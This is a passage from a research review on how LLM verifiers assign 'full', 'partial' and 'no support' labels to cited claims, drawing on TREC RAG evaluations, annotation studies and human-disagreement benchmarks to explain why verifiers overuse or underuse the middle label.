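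The judge's labels complicate that conclusion. Across the 537 pairs, the judge chose "full support" for half, while GPT-4o and a second model, Llama 3.1 405B, each chose "partial support" for about half. The assessors chose "no support" for 47%. To use "partial support" as often as the models did, the judge would have had to avoid "no support" almost entirely. The re-judging therefore suggests that the assessors were too strict. It doesn't show that GPT-4o was right to choose "partial support" so often, because the judge gave many of those pairs "full support".

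A lenient judge would also agree with GPT-4o more often than with the assessors, for reasons that have little to do with accuracy. According to the reconstructed table, someone who labelled every from-scratch disagreement "full support" without reading it would match GPT-4o in 36% of cases and the assessors in 24%. The independent judge matched both more often than that, but part of GPT-4o's lead comes from its more generous labels.

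A more serious limitation is that the sample contains only disagreements. Nobody re-judged the 56% of pairs on which the assessor and GPT-4o agreed, and both can be wrong in the same way. At best, if the independent judge had confirmed every one of those labels, GPT-4o would match the judge on about 0.56 + 0.51 × 0.44 = 78% of all pairs, and the assessors would match on about 70%. Re-judging only disagreements can't lower the corrected score, because it never checks the answers already counted as correct.

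Medical laboratories face this problem when they evaluate new diagnostic tests against an imperfect standard. *The American Society for Microbiology collaboration with the CDC* gives "discrepant testing" as an example of bias in such evaluations. *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel* shows one way to handle it. The researchers re-tested samples on which the two methods disagreed and reported the results, but did not use them to recalculate the test's performance.

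When the from-scratch topics were re-judged, kappa was 0.29 between the independent judge and GPT-4o, and −0.03 between the independent judge and the assessors. These values can't be compared with kappas from an ordinary sample. When GPT-4o and the assessor disagree on a pair, a judge that matches one contradicts the other, so a low or negative kappa with one of them is largely a result of how the sample was chosen. Llama 3.1 had a kappa of 0.60 with GPT-4o and −0.20 with the assessors. It received the same prompt, and its agreement with GPT-4o is better evidence of shared tendencies than of both models independently reaching the right answer.

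### When assessors could see the model's label

On the other 14 topics, the assessors saw GPT-4o's label before choosing their own, which the researchers call post-editing. Agreement rose from 56% to 72% over 4,165 pairs, and kappa, calculated from the published percentages, rose from 0.33 to 0.57.

The largest change was in the middle column:

| Assessors' label when GPT-4o chose "partial support" | From scratch | Post-editing |
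|---|---|---|
| Partial support | 33% | 59% |
| No support | 42% | 27% |
| Full support | 25% | 15% |

GPT-4o still used "partial support" more often than the assessors did, 1,330 times against 1,076, but the excess had shrunk from 47% to 24%.

Anchoring is one explanation. People who see a suggested answer tend to stay close to it, especially when the right answer isn't obvious, and "partial support" is the label a careful reader can most easily be persuaded to accept. In both parts of the study, assessors changed GPT-4o's "full support" to "no support" in 13% of cases. Seeing the label apparently changed mostly the verdicts that were open to argument, and did not stop assessors from rejecting what they considered gross errors.

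Another possibility is that GPT-4o's labels helped assessors correct mistakes, such as missing a supporting sentence near the end of a passage. If the labels had mainly done this, the assessors should usually have been right in the disagreements that remained. The independent judge's verdicts don't show this clearly. The judge agreed with the assessors in 37% of the disagreements from the post-editing topics, against 31% on the from-scratch topics, and with GPT-4o in 52% against 51%. With about 210 and 330 pairs in the two samples, a six-point difference could easily be chance.

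The topics also differed, so the post-editing pairs may have been easier. GPT-4o used "partial support" slightly less on them, for 32% of pairs instead of 36%. If assessors had agreed with each of GPT-4o's labels as often as they did when judging from scratch, this change in the mix of labels would have raised overall agreement only from 56% to about 57%. But the topics could have been easier in ways that the mix of labels doesn't show, and the published comparison can't rule this out. Separating the three explanations would require two groups of assessors to judge the same pairs, one with the model's labels and one without, preferably with some deliberately wrong labels mixed in. NIST's *2024 RAG Search Track* data page does record conditions in which assessors learned of a model's rating, but for a different task in the same track, judging whether documents are relevant.

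Anchoring seems the most likely main cause, because the change is concentrated in the label on which people are easiest to persuade. If so, 56% is the better estimate of how often people and GPT-4o agree when each judges alone.

### Does the pattern recur?

TREC repeated the exercise in 2025 with longer, multi-sentence questions and a newer verifier, OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS 120B. It kept the three labels and their weights of 1, 0.5 and 0. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) lists scores for 17 questions.

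The inflation appears again in the 55 systems that have scores from both NIST's assessors and GPT-OSS. GPT-OSS scored nearly all of them higher than the assessors did. Their average weighted precision is about 0.44 by the assessors' labels and 0.58 by the model's. The gap, computed from unrounded values, is 0.13, compared with 0.11 in the 2024 pairs.

Upadhyay and colleagues report weighted scores without label counts, so it is unknown whether the middle label is again responsible for the gap. GPT-OSS could have produced the gap by moving about 26% of the pairs from "no support" to "partial support", or 13% from "no support" to "full support". It could also have moved 26% from "partial support" to "full support", which would mean it used the middle label less often than the assessors did. The 2025 results are therefore evidence of leniency, but only weak evidence that "partial support" is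 overused.

Upadhyay and colleagues again find that the two rankings of whole systems agree well, and they call GPT-OSS a reliable surrogate for assessors at that level. But the inflation varied widely between systems. One system's score rose by 0.04, from 0.75 to 0.79, and another's by 0.31, from 0.49 to 0.80. Such uneven inflation can mislead a team that is trying to improve its system. In an abstract in NIST's *Proceedings* (2025), Zizhen Li and Hai-Tao Yu describe adding a step that rewrites their system's first-draft answers. The rewriting raised weighted precision from 0.578 to 0.690 by the assessors' labels, but lowered it from 0.783 to 0.772 by GPT-OSS's labels. A team with only the automatic scores would have seen no reason to keep the step.

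A lenient verifier can overuse "fully supported" instead of "partial support". In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), 15 researchers checked 80 claims from AI-written reports against their citations. The verifier agreed with them 69% of the time on whether a claim was fully supported. In 85% of the disagreements, the verifier had chosen full support and the researcher had not. Agreement rose to 75% when the study excluded one system whose claims were often unclear, so some of the disagreement came from the wording of the claims.

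The most favourable result for a middle label comes from the clinical study by Zhang and colleagues. Two annotators checked 70 of deepseek-v4-flash's verdicts on claims and quotations, including 30 of "partially supported". One annotator agreed with 26 of those 30 and the other with 25, compared with a third for GPT-4o at TREC. Both annotators thought that all the partial verdicts they rejected should have been "fully supported".

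The two studies differ in material as well as in model, so the better result may not be due to the newer model alone. GPT-4o went wrong mainly on pairs that the assessors considered unsupported, which made up 35% of the TREC sample. Such pairs were rare in the clinical study, at least in the answers by claude-opus-5, so the verifier had few chances to mistake an irrelevant passage for partial support.

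Verifiers also overuse "partial support" for claims that deserve full support, though to a lesser degree. The annotators would have upgraded four or five of the 30 sampled partial verdicts (13% to 17%) to full support. If that rate held for claude-opus-5's 399 partially supported claims, its strict support rate would rise from 37.8% to between 46% and 48%. This projection is rough because the sample was small and not specific to that model.

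## Why a verifier uses the middle label too often or too rarely

GPT-4o used "partial support" too often at TREC, possibly because of the sentences it graded, the model's tendencies or the wording of the prompt. A good explanation also has to fit the studies in which a verifier used the middle label too rarely.

### Long sentences

The more separate claims a sentence makes, the more likely it is that a source backs only some of them. Suppose a sentence makes *n* claims and the source backs each one with probability *p*, independently of the others. The sentence has full support with probability pⁿ and no support with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. In all other cases "partial" is right:

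P(partial) = 1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a sentence makes four claims and the source supports each independently with probability 0.8, it supports all four with probability 0.410 and none with probability 0.002. "Partial" is then the correct label for 59% of such sentences (1 − 0.410 − 0.002 = 0.59), even though the source supports 80% of the individual claims. For sentences with two claims, "partial" is correct 32% of the time.

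The claims in a real sentence are rarely independent. A passage about the wrong singer supports none of them, and a passage that the sentence closely paraphrases supports them all. "Partial" should therefore be the correct label for real sentences of this length less than 59% of the time.

The calculation explains why the middle label is common, but not why a verifier uses it more than people who read the same sentences. That happens only if the verifier and the people treat the parts of a sentence differently, which they sometimes do. Thakur and colleagues print a passage in which Jake Gyllenhaal "could feel the age difference" with Taylor Swift, who was heartbroken afterwards. The answer that cited it added that Gyllenhaal was not ready to commit and that Swift had an easier time with people of a similar age, such as Joe Jonas. The printed text mentions neither point, but the human assessor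 chose "full support", while GPT-4o chose "partial support", which seems right.

When an assessor overlooks unsupported details in a claim and GPT-4o doesn't, GPT-4o appears to use the middle label too often. But most of its extra middle labels in the TREC data were for pairs that assessors had labelled "no support". The claim's length can explain those only where GPT-4o counted support for one minor part that the assessor ignored.

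Short claims offer a better test. *The Great Nugget Recall* (2025) covers another task from the same TREC track, which used "nuggets", short facts that a good answer should contain. They averaged only 7 to 8.5 tokens (words or pieces of words). NIST's assessors and GPT-4o decided whether each system's answer supported each nugget:

| | No support | Partial support | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 topics, assessors | 57.9% | 6.6% | 35.6% |
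| 36 topics, GPT-4o | 54.1% | 18.7% | 27.2% |
| 20 topics, assessors | 62.9% | 3.5% | 33.6% |
| 20 topics, GPT-4o | 57.8% | 17.6% | 24.6% |

GPT-4o used the middle label three to five times as often as the assessors did, on short claims with little room for separate parts. A verifier can therefore overuse the label even when sentences are not long. About two thirds of the extra middle labels replaced "support", so GPT-4o was mostly too strict here, whereas it had been too lenient with citations.

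The assessors had written or edited the nuggets themselves, which may explain some of the difference. They knew what each nugget was meant to capture and could accept an answer that conveyed it, while GPT-4o had only the nugget's wording. *The Great Nugget Recall* also mentions that the prompt may have been responsible.

### A shared topic

Some of GPT-4o's surplus of middle labels at TREC came from passages that shared a theme with the sentence but supported none of it. Research on relevance, meaning whether a passage helps to answer a search query, suggests that this effect can be strong. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) had four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters grade passages from 0 (not relevant) to 3 (perfectly relevant). The models graded 45% to 67% of passages higher than humans did and only 5% to 12% lower. They often gave irrelevant passages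 a 1 or a 2, but rarely a 3.

Yu and colleagues added a single sentence to the start of irrelevant passages to see what the models were responding to. For the query "do goldfish grow", one added sentence stated only that the terms "goldfish" and "grow" appear together as an example of word grouping. Another answered the query without using either word. Gemma-3-4B graded passages with these two kinds of sentence about equally, but Qwen-3-8B mostly gave passages with the word-grouping sentence a 0. Gemma gave most of the passages the top grade when the added text was the query itself.

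This resembles GPT-4o's errors with citations. However, a relevance grade of 1 means "related", so a passage can correctly get that grade for its topic alone, which is not enough for "partial support". A verifier that took "partial" to mean "related" would make the same errors as GPT-4o, but Yu and colleagues did not test support labels.

Not all models overrate relevance. *LLMs as Assessors* (2026) describes GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini as very strict. On documents that people had judged relevant, GPT-4.1-mini was less accurate than the much simpler Llama-3.1-8B, and more capable models were generally more conservative. The task had no middle grade, so these results are evidence only about leniency.

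### Hedging

A rater who can't decide between the two ends of a scale can limit the damage by choosing the middle. Suppose the probabilities are 0.45 for full support, 0.10 for partial and 0.45 for none, and the labels score 1, 0.5 and 0. The expected absolute error of each choice is:

- full: 0.10 × 0.5 + 0.45 × 1 = 0.50
- partial: 0.45 × 0.5 + 0.45 × 0.5 = 0.45
- none: 0.45 × 1 + 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.50

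"Partial" is the least likely label to be right here, but it has the lowest expected error, as it does whenever neither end label has a probability above one half. If only exact matches counted, either end label would be a better choice.

But a model doesn't have to choose labels this way, and the TREC prompt didn't mention scores or penalties. A model that outputs its most probable label would never choose "partial" in this example, and one that samples from the probabilities would choose it a tenth of the time. Hedging occurs only if training has made "partial" the most probable output in doubtful cases.

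Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, propose that models come to favour the middle of a scale when developers train them on human preferences. People tend to avoid the ends of rating scales, and the models may learn to do the same. The researchers tested models on the Clock Drawing Test, in which patients draw a clock showing ten past eleven and a rater scores the drawing from 0 to 5. They gave GPT-5 97 drawings that humans had scored 0 and 100 drawings at each score from 1 to 5. GPT-5 scored 57 of the 97 zeros as 1 and 60 of the 100 fives as 4. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet favoured the middle even more.

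Some drift towards the centre is unavoidable, because a wrong score for a 0 can only be too high, and for a 5 only too low. The researchers therefore compared GPT-5 with an image model they had trained on scored drawings. GPT-5 erred towards the centre on 34.0% of the drawings and the trained model on 25.6%. GPT-5 does drift more, but by much less than the raw counts suggest.

GPT-5 probably couldn't distinguish a drawing that deserved a 4 from one that deserved a 5. In the researchers' results, it gave a 5 to 26 of the drawings that deserved a 4 and to only 22 of those that deserved a 5. The researchers cite the 26 as evidence that GPT-5 could recognise a top drawing but was reluctant to give it a 5. However, such a rater would still give 5s more often to the better drawings.

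When the prompt included 30 scored drawings, GPT-5's accuracy rose from 22% to 52% on the fives and from 35% to 41% on the zeros, which also suggests that the boundaries between scores had been unclear without examples. The researchers removed the medical vocabulary in case it was making the scores more cautious, but accuracy on the fives fell to 5%. They did not compare a model before and after preference training, so their explanation remains a hypothesis.

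Hedging doesn't explain the TREC citation results well. A verifier that hedges should use both end labels less, but GPT-4o chose "full support" more often than the assessors did. Hedging fits the nugget results better, because GPT-4o used both end labels less there. In the relevance study, the models were also very confident when they wrongly accepted a passage. The average probability of the chosen grade was between 0.87 and 0.99, far from the even split in the example. This doesn't rule out a habit of hedging learned in training, since a model can be confident that "partial" is the expected answer to a doubtful case.

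### Definitions and tie-breaking rules

A prompt can also include a rule for doubtful cases. In their study of clinical quotations, Zhang and colleagues instructed the verifier to choose the stricter verdict when it couldn't decide between two. It had to choose "partially supported" over "fully supported", and "not supported" over "partially supported". Such a rule should produce errors on the strict side, and every partial verdict that the annotators rejected was too strict. The TREC prompt only told GPT-4o to use its best judgment. Nobody has published results for the clinical prompt without its rule, so the size of the effect is unknown.

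Two other rules in the clinical prompt keep claims from getting the middle label. If the quotation contradicts any point in a claim, the claim is labelled "contradicted", even if the rest is supported. A claim is also not marked down over a condition that the question already supplied, such as the kind of patient.

Definitions can have a larger effect than tie-breaking rules. The grading prompt in *Are Finer Citations Always Better?* (2026) calls a statement fully supported if the source backs "most" of its information, and unsupported if most of its key points don't match. Applied to the four-claim sentence above, with "most" taken to mean more than half, the labels become:

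- full (three or four claims backed): 82%
- partial (exactly two): 15%
- none (one or zero): 3%

The correct share of "partial" falls from 59% to 15%, although the sentences and sources are the same. The prompt also restricts full support to statements that are almost identical to part of the source, which is hard to reconcile with "most". How often a verifier used the middle label would depend on which instruction it followed.

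The TREC definitions, by contrast, put a pair in the middle category if there is even a trace of support. Some of GPT-4o's extra middle labels may have arisen because it applied these definitions more literally than the assessors did.

### Which text the verifier breaks into parts

The clearest case of a verifier using the middle label too rarely comes from Xinran Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*. Zhang gave language models a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and asked whether the reference supported the candidate fully, partially or not at all. The four prompt designs differed in what the model had to do before its verdict:

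- split the candidate into single claims and check each against the reference;
- judge the candidate as a whole, using a list of criteria that included correctness and completeness;
- split the reference into single claims and check whether the candidate covers each one;
- split both.

Each of three datasets supplied 200 questions, with two rows for each question. In one row, the candidate was an exact copy of the reference and was labelled "supported". In ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions whose answers cover several readings, the other row contained only the first half of the short answers, and Zhang labelled it "partially supported".

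The models recognised these shares of the 200 partial ASQA rows:

| Model | Split the candidate | Judge as a whole | Split the reference | Split both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus-4.6 | 55.5% | 70.0% | 95.0% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 16.0% | 46.5% | 87.0% | 61.0% |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 12.5% | 45.5% | 74.5% | 52.0% |
| Sonnet-4.6 | 43.0% | 62.0% | – | – |

One question asks when construction of the Sydney Harbour Bridge started. The reference answer gives 28 July 1923 and adds that work on the arch began only on 26 October 1928. The candidate answer gives just the first date. When Opus-4.6 split the candidate answer into claims, it found one, which the reference backs, and answered "supported". A list of the candidate's claims can't show what the candidate leaves out. When Opus-4.6 split the reference answer into claims instead, it answered "partially supported".

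By the usual test of support, "supported" is correct, because construction started on 28 July 1923 according to the reference. But Zhang states that the labels measure completeness, meaning how much of the reference the candidate covers, so the 16% figure isn't evidence that GPT-4.1 missed unsupported claims. The prompts listed the three labels without defining them, and the models had to infer whether to judge support or completeness.

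In a smaller test on 50 ASQA rows, Zhang reworded the first design to ask for "factual accuracy and completeness". Opus-4.6 still scored 78%, whereas three versions of the whole-answer design scored 88% to 94%. A list of what the reference contains seems to help more than a reminder to look for omissions.

Zhang then labelled 60 rows by hand, using a looser standard closer to factual correctness. The hand labels differed from the constructed ones on nine rows, all of them "partial" ASQA rows that Zhang considered supported. In one, the candidate correctly dated the ratification of the 13th Amendment to 6 December 1865 but omitted its earlier passage. The number of correct verdicts out of 60 changed as follows:

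| Design | Opus-4.6 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split the candidate | 53 → 54 | 49 → 54 | 48 → 55 |
| Judge as a whole | 55 → 52 | 50 → 53 | 50 → 53 |
| Split the reference | 59 → 50 | 56 → 51 | 55 → 52 |

With the constructed labels, judging the answer as a whole beat splitting the candidate for every model. With the hand labels, splitting the candidate beat whole-answer judging, but by only one or two rows, and splitting the reference went from best to worst. One person assigned the hand labels and may have seen the models' verdicts. Even so, the example shows that a design can appear to use the middle label too rarely under one set of labels and too often under another.

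Splitting the reference can also produce too many partial verdicts. Zhang had two models write their own answers to 50 ASQA questions and treated the complete answers as supported. GPT-4.1 accepted 23% of them when it split the reference, compared with 48% when it split the candidate and 64% when it split neither. Some of these answers did omit part of the reference, so not all of the rejections were mistakes.

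A verifier can also choose the middle label when an answer contradicts the reference, which is a separate problem from omissions. TruthfulQA contains questions that invite common misconceptions, such as which side of the road one has to drive on. The reference answer is that it depends on the country, and the candidate answer is "the right side". Opus-4.6 chose "unsupported" when it split either the reference or the candidate, but "partially supported" when it judged the answer as a whole. Across the dataset, models caught 93% to 96% of the false answers when they split the candidate, and 87% to 94% when they judged it as a whole.

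### Partial matches in bibliographic records

*BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) reports another verifier that used "partial" less often than a person did. It graded bibliographic fields, such as a paper's title, year or DOI (a permanent identifier), rather than claims. A program first handled the fields that were missing or matched a correct record. For the rest, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite answered two yes-or-no questions. The first was whether the value overlapped meaningfully with a correct one. If it did, the label was "partial". If not, the second question was whether the value clearly came from another paper, and the label was "substituted" if it did and "fabricated" if it didn't.

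An annotator labelled 521 of these fields with the same two questions:

| | Human: fabricated | Human: partial | Human: substituted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Model: fabricated** | 98 | 44 | 16 | 158 |
| **Model: partial** | 1 | 252 | 12 | 265 |
| **Model: substituted** | 13 | 16 | 69 | 98 |
| **Total** | 112 | 312 | 97 | 521 |

The model chose "partial" 265 times and the annotator 312 times. When the model did choose it, the annotator agreed in 95% of cases.

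Most of the shortfall arose because the annotator and the model had different instructions for entry types. The annotator followed a guideline that counted related entry types, such as "article" and "misc", as partial matches. The model's criteria gave examples for authors, titles and dates but none for entry types, and the model labelled these mismatches "fabricated" in 37 fields. If the model's criteria had included this rule, it would have used "partial" 302 times, close to the annotator's 312.

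Rao and Callison-Burch attribute another 29 disagreements to DOIs, where the model treated a preprint and its published version as different papers. But their table can include at most 16 such disagreements, because only 16 fields were labeled "substituted" by the model and "partial" by the annotator.

The task design also gave the model little opportunity to use "partial" as a hedge. "Partial" was the most favourable label it could give, because the program had already handled the exact matches. If the model could not tell whether a value overlapped with a correct one, the procedure counted that as no overlap, which led to a less favourable label.

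### How the mix of items changes the direction

Whether a verifier overuses a label depends on the items as well as on its error rates. At TREC, GPT-4o chose "partial support" for 48.6% of the pairs that the assessors considered partial and for 31.8% of the others. If *q* is the share of partial pairs according to the assessors, GPT-4o's own share is

0.486q + 0.318(1 − q)

The two shares are equal when q is about 0.38. In the actual sample q was 0.25, so GPT-4o overused the label. If 60% of the pairs were partial and its error rates stayed the same, it would use the label for only 42% of all pairs, underusing it. Any verifier that makes mistakes in both directions has a similar break-even point.

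The studies broadly follow this pattern. The table shows how often the middle label appears among the reference labels and among the verifier's verdicts. The shares for ASQA come from the published accuracy figures.

| Items | Reference labels | Verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Nuggets, 20 topics (GPT-4o) | 3.5% | 17.6% |
| Nuggets, 36 topics (GPT-4o) | 6.6% | 18.7% |
| TREC citations, from scratch (GPT-4o) | 24.5% | 35.9% |
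| ASQA, split the reference (GPT-4.1) | 50% | 44% |
| ASQA, split the candidate (GPT-4.1) | 50% | 8–10% |
| Bibliographic fields (Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite) | 59.9% | 50.9% |

The verifiers overused the middle label where it was rare and underused it where it was common. The tasks and models differ too much for the table to prove that the mix of items caused this. But the two ASQA results use the same model and items, and changing only the prompt moved the label's share from under 10% to 44%.

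Whether a verifier uses the middle label too often or too rarely depends mainly on how common partial items are, which answers score well against the reference labels, and which label the prompt assigns to doubtful cases. The model's own bias probably matters too, but it can vary between tasks. GPT-4o was too lenient with citations and too strict with nuggets in the same year's TREC track, so a bias found in one audit may not carry over to another with different items or instructions.

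## Claims on which careful human annotators disagree

We can say that a verifier overuses a label only if we assume that the human label is right. When several people label the same item, researchers usually take the majority label as the reference. They reason that each item has one correct label, that annotators who choose another are mistaken, and that most people won't make the same mistake, so a good verifier should match the majority. *Lost in Inference* points out that majority labels also simplify annotation and scoring.

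This argument has three premises, each of which is false for some items: disagreement is error, more care removes it, and the majority reading is right.

### Is disagreement error?

Benchmark builders usually treat minority labels as "annotation noise", according to *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025). Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019) tested that assumption in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*. They took 100 sentence pairs from each of five entailment datasets and had 50 crowd workers rate each pair on a slider from −50 (the second sentence is definitely false, given the first) to 50 (definitely true), with 0 for cases the first sentence leaves open. After removing unreliable workers, the researchers had 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each.

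Pavlick and Kwiatkowski tested whether disagreement is only error, in which case the ratings for a pair should cluster around one value. They set aside ten ratings per pair and fitted two statistical models to the rest, one with a single peak and one that allowed several. The two models predicted the unseen ratings equally well for most pairs, but where they differed, the model that allowed several peaks nearly always did better. Where it did better, the unseen ratings split in the same way as the others, which random mistakes would not produce.

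A recurring split among annotators could still come from a shared mistake, such as a third of readers overlooking the same word. Written explanations help distinguish such mistakes from defensible readings. *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023) includes 12 pairs on which the original annotators had been unanimous. The new annotators' most common label matched the original on all 12, but some annotators chose other labels and gave legitimate reasons. A unanimous vote among a few people therefore doesn't rule out a second defensible reading.

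### Do more care and more evidence remove it?

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski deliberately kept their instructions short, so stricter rules might have produced more agreement. When the entailment task was new, researchers argued about how strict its rules should be. As Pavlick and Kwiatkowski recount, Zaenen and colleagues called in 2005 for a more precise definition that limited the use of world knowledge. Manning replied in 2006 that annotators should judge as they naturally would.

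A rule can settle some cases. *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference* (2022) lists how many people count as "many people" as one source of disagreement, and a guideline could set a number. Annotators would then agree because of the rule, even though the evidence would be no clearer.

More evidence doesn't reliably reduce disagreement either. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (Riedler, Orth and colleagues, 2026) tests this on 225 pairs from SNLI, where the first sentence of each pair is an image caption. Five people judged each pair from the caption, and the same five later judged it from the image. An image shows far more than its caption, and earlier annotators had reached a definite verdict from the image for two thirds of these pairs. Even so, the labels became more uniform for only 63 pairs and more divided for 85. The number of unanimous pairs fell from 105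 to 92. With five annotators, some of these changes are due to chance, and the average change was too small to distinguish from zero.

Annotators were fairly confident even when they disagreed. On pairs that split three to two, their average confidence was about 4.7 on a scale from 1 to 6, compared with 5.4 on unanimous pairs.

### Ambiguity and error in fourteen benchmarks

Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, looked for the same problem in 14 benchmarks used to test verifiers, including the eleven in LLM-AggreFact. They first used a language model to discard statements that can't be checked on their own, such as "The band will be inducted anyway". This removed about 42% of the examples. They then dropped statements copied from the document and balanced the labels, which left 1,749 examples, each labelled as attributable to its document or not.

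Reading one example took about four minutes, so they used models to narrow the set. Four large models judged every example, and for 40% of the examples at least one model disagreed with the human label. Another model then checked whether the dissenting model's reasoning was complete, coherent and faithful, which left 344 examples. Two of the researchers read each of these together with the model's reasoning. They noted whether the reasoning was correct and whether any point was debatable, and a second round caught slips. The 344 examples fell into three groups:

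- 159 were ambiguous, because the two readers disagreed or saw a debatable point;
- 117 were mislabelled, because both readers sided with the model and saw nothing to debate;
- 68 were model errors.

The first premise is partly right, since 117 labels were wrong. But ambiguous examples were more common, and the original label was clearly correct in only a fifth of the disputes.

Of the 1,749 examples, 9.1% were ambiguous and 6.7% were mislabelled, but these are not rates for the benchmarks as a whole. The first filter had already removed many vague statements, and nobody read the 1,405 examples that the models did not flag. On the other hand, the readers were shown a model's argument, and a single debatable point was enough for an example to count as ambiguous.

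Seo and colleagues sorted the ambiguous examples by their main cause:

| Kind | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual | 37.7% | The claim is about the photographer Terry Richardson, and the document says only "Richardson" |
| Linguistic | 29.6% | The claim says that the betting company Paddy Power apologised for a tweet, and the document quotes a spokesperson: "It was a joke, and no offense was meant" |
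| Knowledge | 20.1% | The claim says that the Araona language has the Spanish ñ, and the document lists only the phonetic symbol for that sound |
| Numerical | 10.1% | The claim gives an average weight of "around 198 pounds", and the document gives 197.9 |

The remaining 2.5% fitted none of these. Some of the examples are more convincing than others. The Paddy Power quotation could reasonably count as an apology or as an excuse, but few careful readers would deny that 197.9 is "around 198".

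Seo and colleagues then corrected the wrong labels and moved the ambiguous examples to a separate set. They call the 1,590 cleaned examples ClearFacts and the 159 ambiguous ones, which keep their original labels, GrayFacts. The table shows macro-F1 scores for six of the nine models they compared, with ranks in brackets:

| Model | Before cleaning | ClearFacts | GrayFacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 (1) | 86.0 (1) | 26.7 |
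| MiniCheck 7B | 73.4 (2) | 81.2 (5) | 30.9 |
| o1 | 72.7 (3) | 85.4 (2) | 9.4 |
| R1-Qwen2.5 32B | 70.8 (4) | 82.9 (3) | 8.7 |
| R1-Llama3.3 70B | 69.7 (5) | 81.7 (4) | 11.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.0 (9) | 67.2 (9) | 13.5 |

MiniCheck, a small model trained specially for this task, fell from second place to fifth, and three larger reasoning models each moved up one. The other models kept their places.

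### Why the scores on GrayFacts are so low

On GrayFacts, o1 scored far lower than a coin flip would, because of how Seo and colleagues chose the examples. They suggest that the benchmarks label ambiguous cases in different ways, which may be true but doesn't explain scores so far below guessing.

An example could enter GrayFacts only if a large model had rejected its human label, and the score then measures agreement with that same label. Suppose 100 examples each have two defensible labels, and a model picks each label half the time. It will match the human label on about 50. If a researcher keeps only the other 50, the model scores 0 on them, although its judgment is no worse. The comparison by Seo and colleagues excluded the four models that had selected the examples. But large models often give similar verdicts, so the selection probably lowered the other models' scores substantially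 too.

The selection may also have affected the ranking on ClearFacts. The procedure could find a wrong label only if one of the four large models disputed it. If only MiniCheck correctly disputed a label, the label stayed in and counted against MiniCheck. The re-judging of disagreements at TREC had a similar limitation.

GrayFacts is more useful for comparing verifiers with each other. o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet agreed on 85.3% of ClearFacts but on only 69.2% of GrayFacts. According to the published percentages, o1 called 136 of the 159 ambiguous examples attributable and Sonnet called 89. Those totals require at least 47 disagreements, and there were 49. o1 therefore accepted all but one of the examples that Sonnet accepted, plus 48 more. The two models differed in how strict they were, and hardly at all in which examples they judged better supported.

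The prompt also affected how strict the models were. The first prompt allowed a model to accept a claim that the document strongly implied. A second prompt told the model to reject a claim if any information was missing, and added nine worked examples. With that prompt, o1 labeled only 96 of the 159 as attributable.

### Which majority, and whose label?

The third premise is true if evidence supports a claim whenever a typical reader would say so, because the majority label is then right by definition. Even then, the majority of a small panel may differ from the majority of all readers. If 60% of all readers would choose "supported" and 40% "not supported", a panel of five will return "not supported" 32% of the time, and a panel of 100 about 2% of the time. *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* (2020) reports that when each item received 100 new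 labels, the original label differed from the new majority label for a noticeable number of items.

A typical reader is also a poor standard for specialised evidence. Most people don't know the phonetic symbol in the Araona example, so a majority could reject a claim that any linguist would accept.

Many studies have only one person label each item, so there is no majority label. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello, 2026) checked 11,943 claims for which Gemini 2.5 Pro had cited a YouTube video. Three models compared each claim with the video's transcript, title, description and upload date. Depending on the subject area, GPT-5.2 rejected 12.2% to 18.7% of the claims, mostly because it judged them overstated. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast rejected between 3.7% and 6.5%.

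Two annotators then labelled separate samples, each split evenly between claims that Gemini 3 Flash had accepted and rejected. The verifiers agreed with them at these rates:

| Annotator | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 | Grok 4.1 Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (102 claims) | 90.2% | 82.4% | 80.4% |
| Second (101 claims) | 95.0% | 94.1% | 90.1% |

All three models agreed more with the second annotator than with the first. GPT-5.2 would have looked much worse than Gemini 3 Flash if compared with the first annotator alone, but about as good if compared with the second alone. GPT-5.2 rejected 12 claims that the first annotator accepted and five that the second accepted. Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello think that GPT-5.2 applied the "overstated" label more strictly than the first annotator did.

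The samples contained different claims, which may explain part of the gap. But the annotators agreed on only 43 of the 49 claims they both labelled in the first sample. A verifier that copied one of them perfectly would match the other on only 88% of those claims, which makes 82% look less poor.

The samples also can't show whether GPT-5.2's stricter judgments were correct. Most of its extra rejections were of claims that Gemini 3 Flash had accepted. Claims accepted by Gemini made up about 95% of the data but only half of each sample, so the annotators can have seen only a handful that GPT-5.2 rejected.

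### When one person can defend two labels

Sometimes a single annotator finds two labels defensible but has to pick one. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call this rating indeterminacy in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. They contrast forced choice, where the annotator gives one label, with a response set, where the annotator marks every label that could reasonably apply.

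Suppose 100 people judge the same claim. Forty think only "supported" is defensible, 30 think only "not supported" is, and 30 could defend either. If those last 30 split evenly when forced to choose, "supported" wins by 55 to 45. If they all choose "not supported" out of caution, "not supported" wins by 60 to 40. The majority label changes although nobody has changed their mind about the evidence. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced-choice labels aren't enough to recover which sets of labels annotators find defensible, unless the instructions tell annotators how to choose when they could defend more than one.

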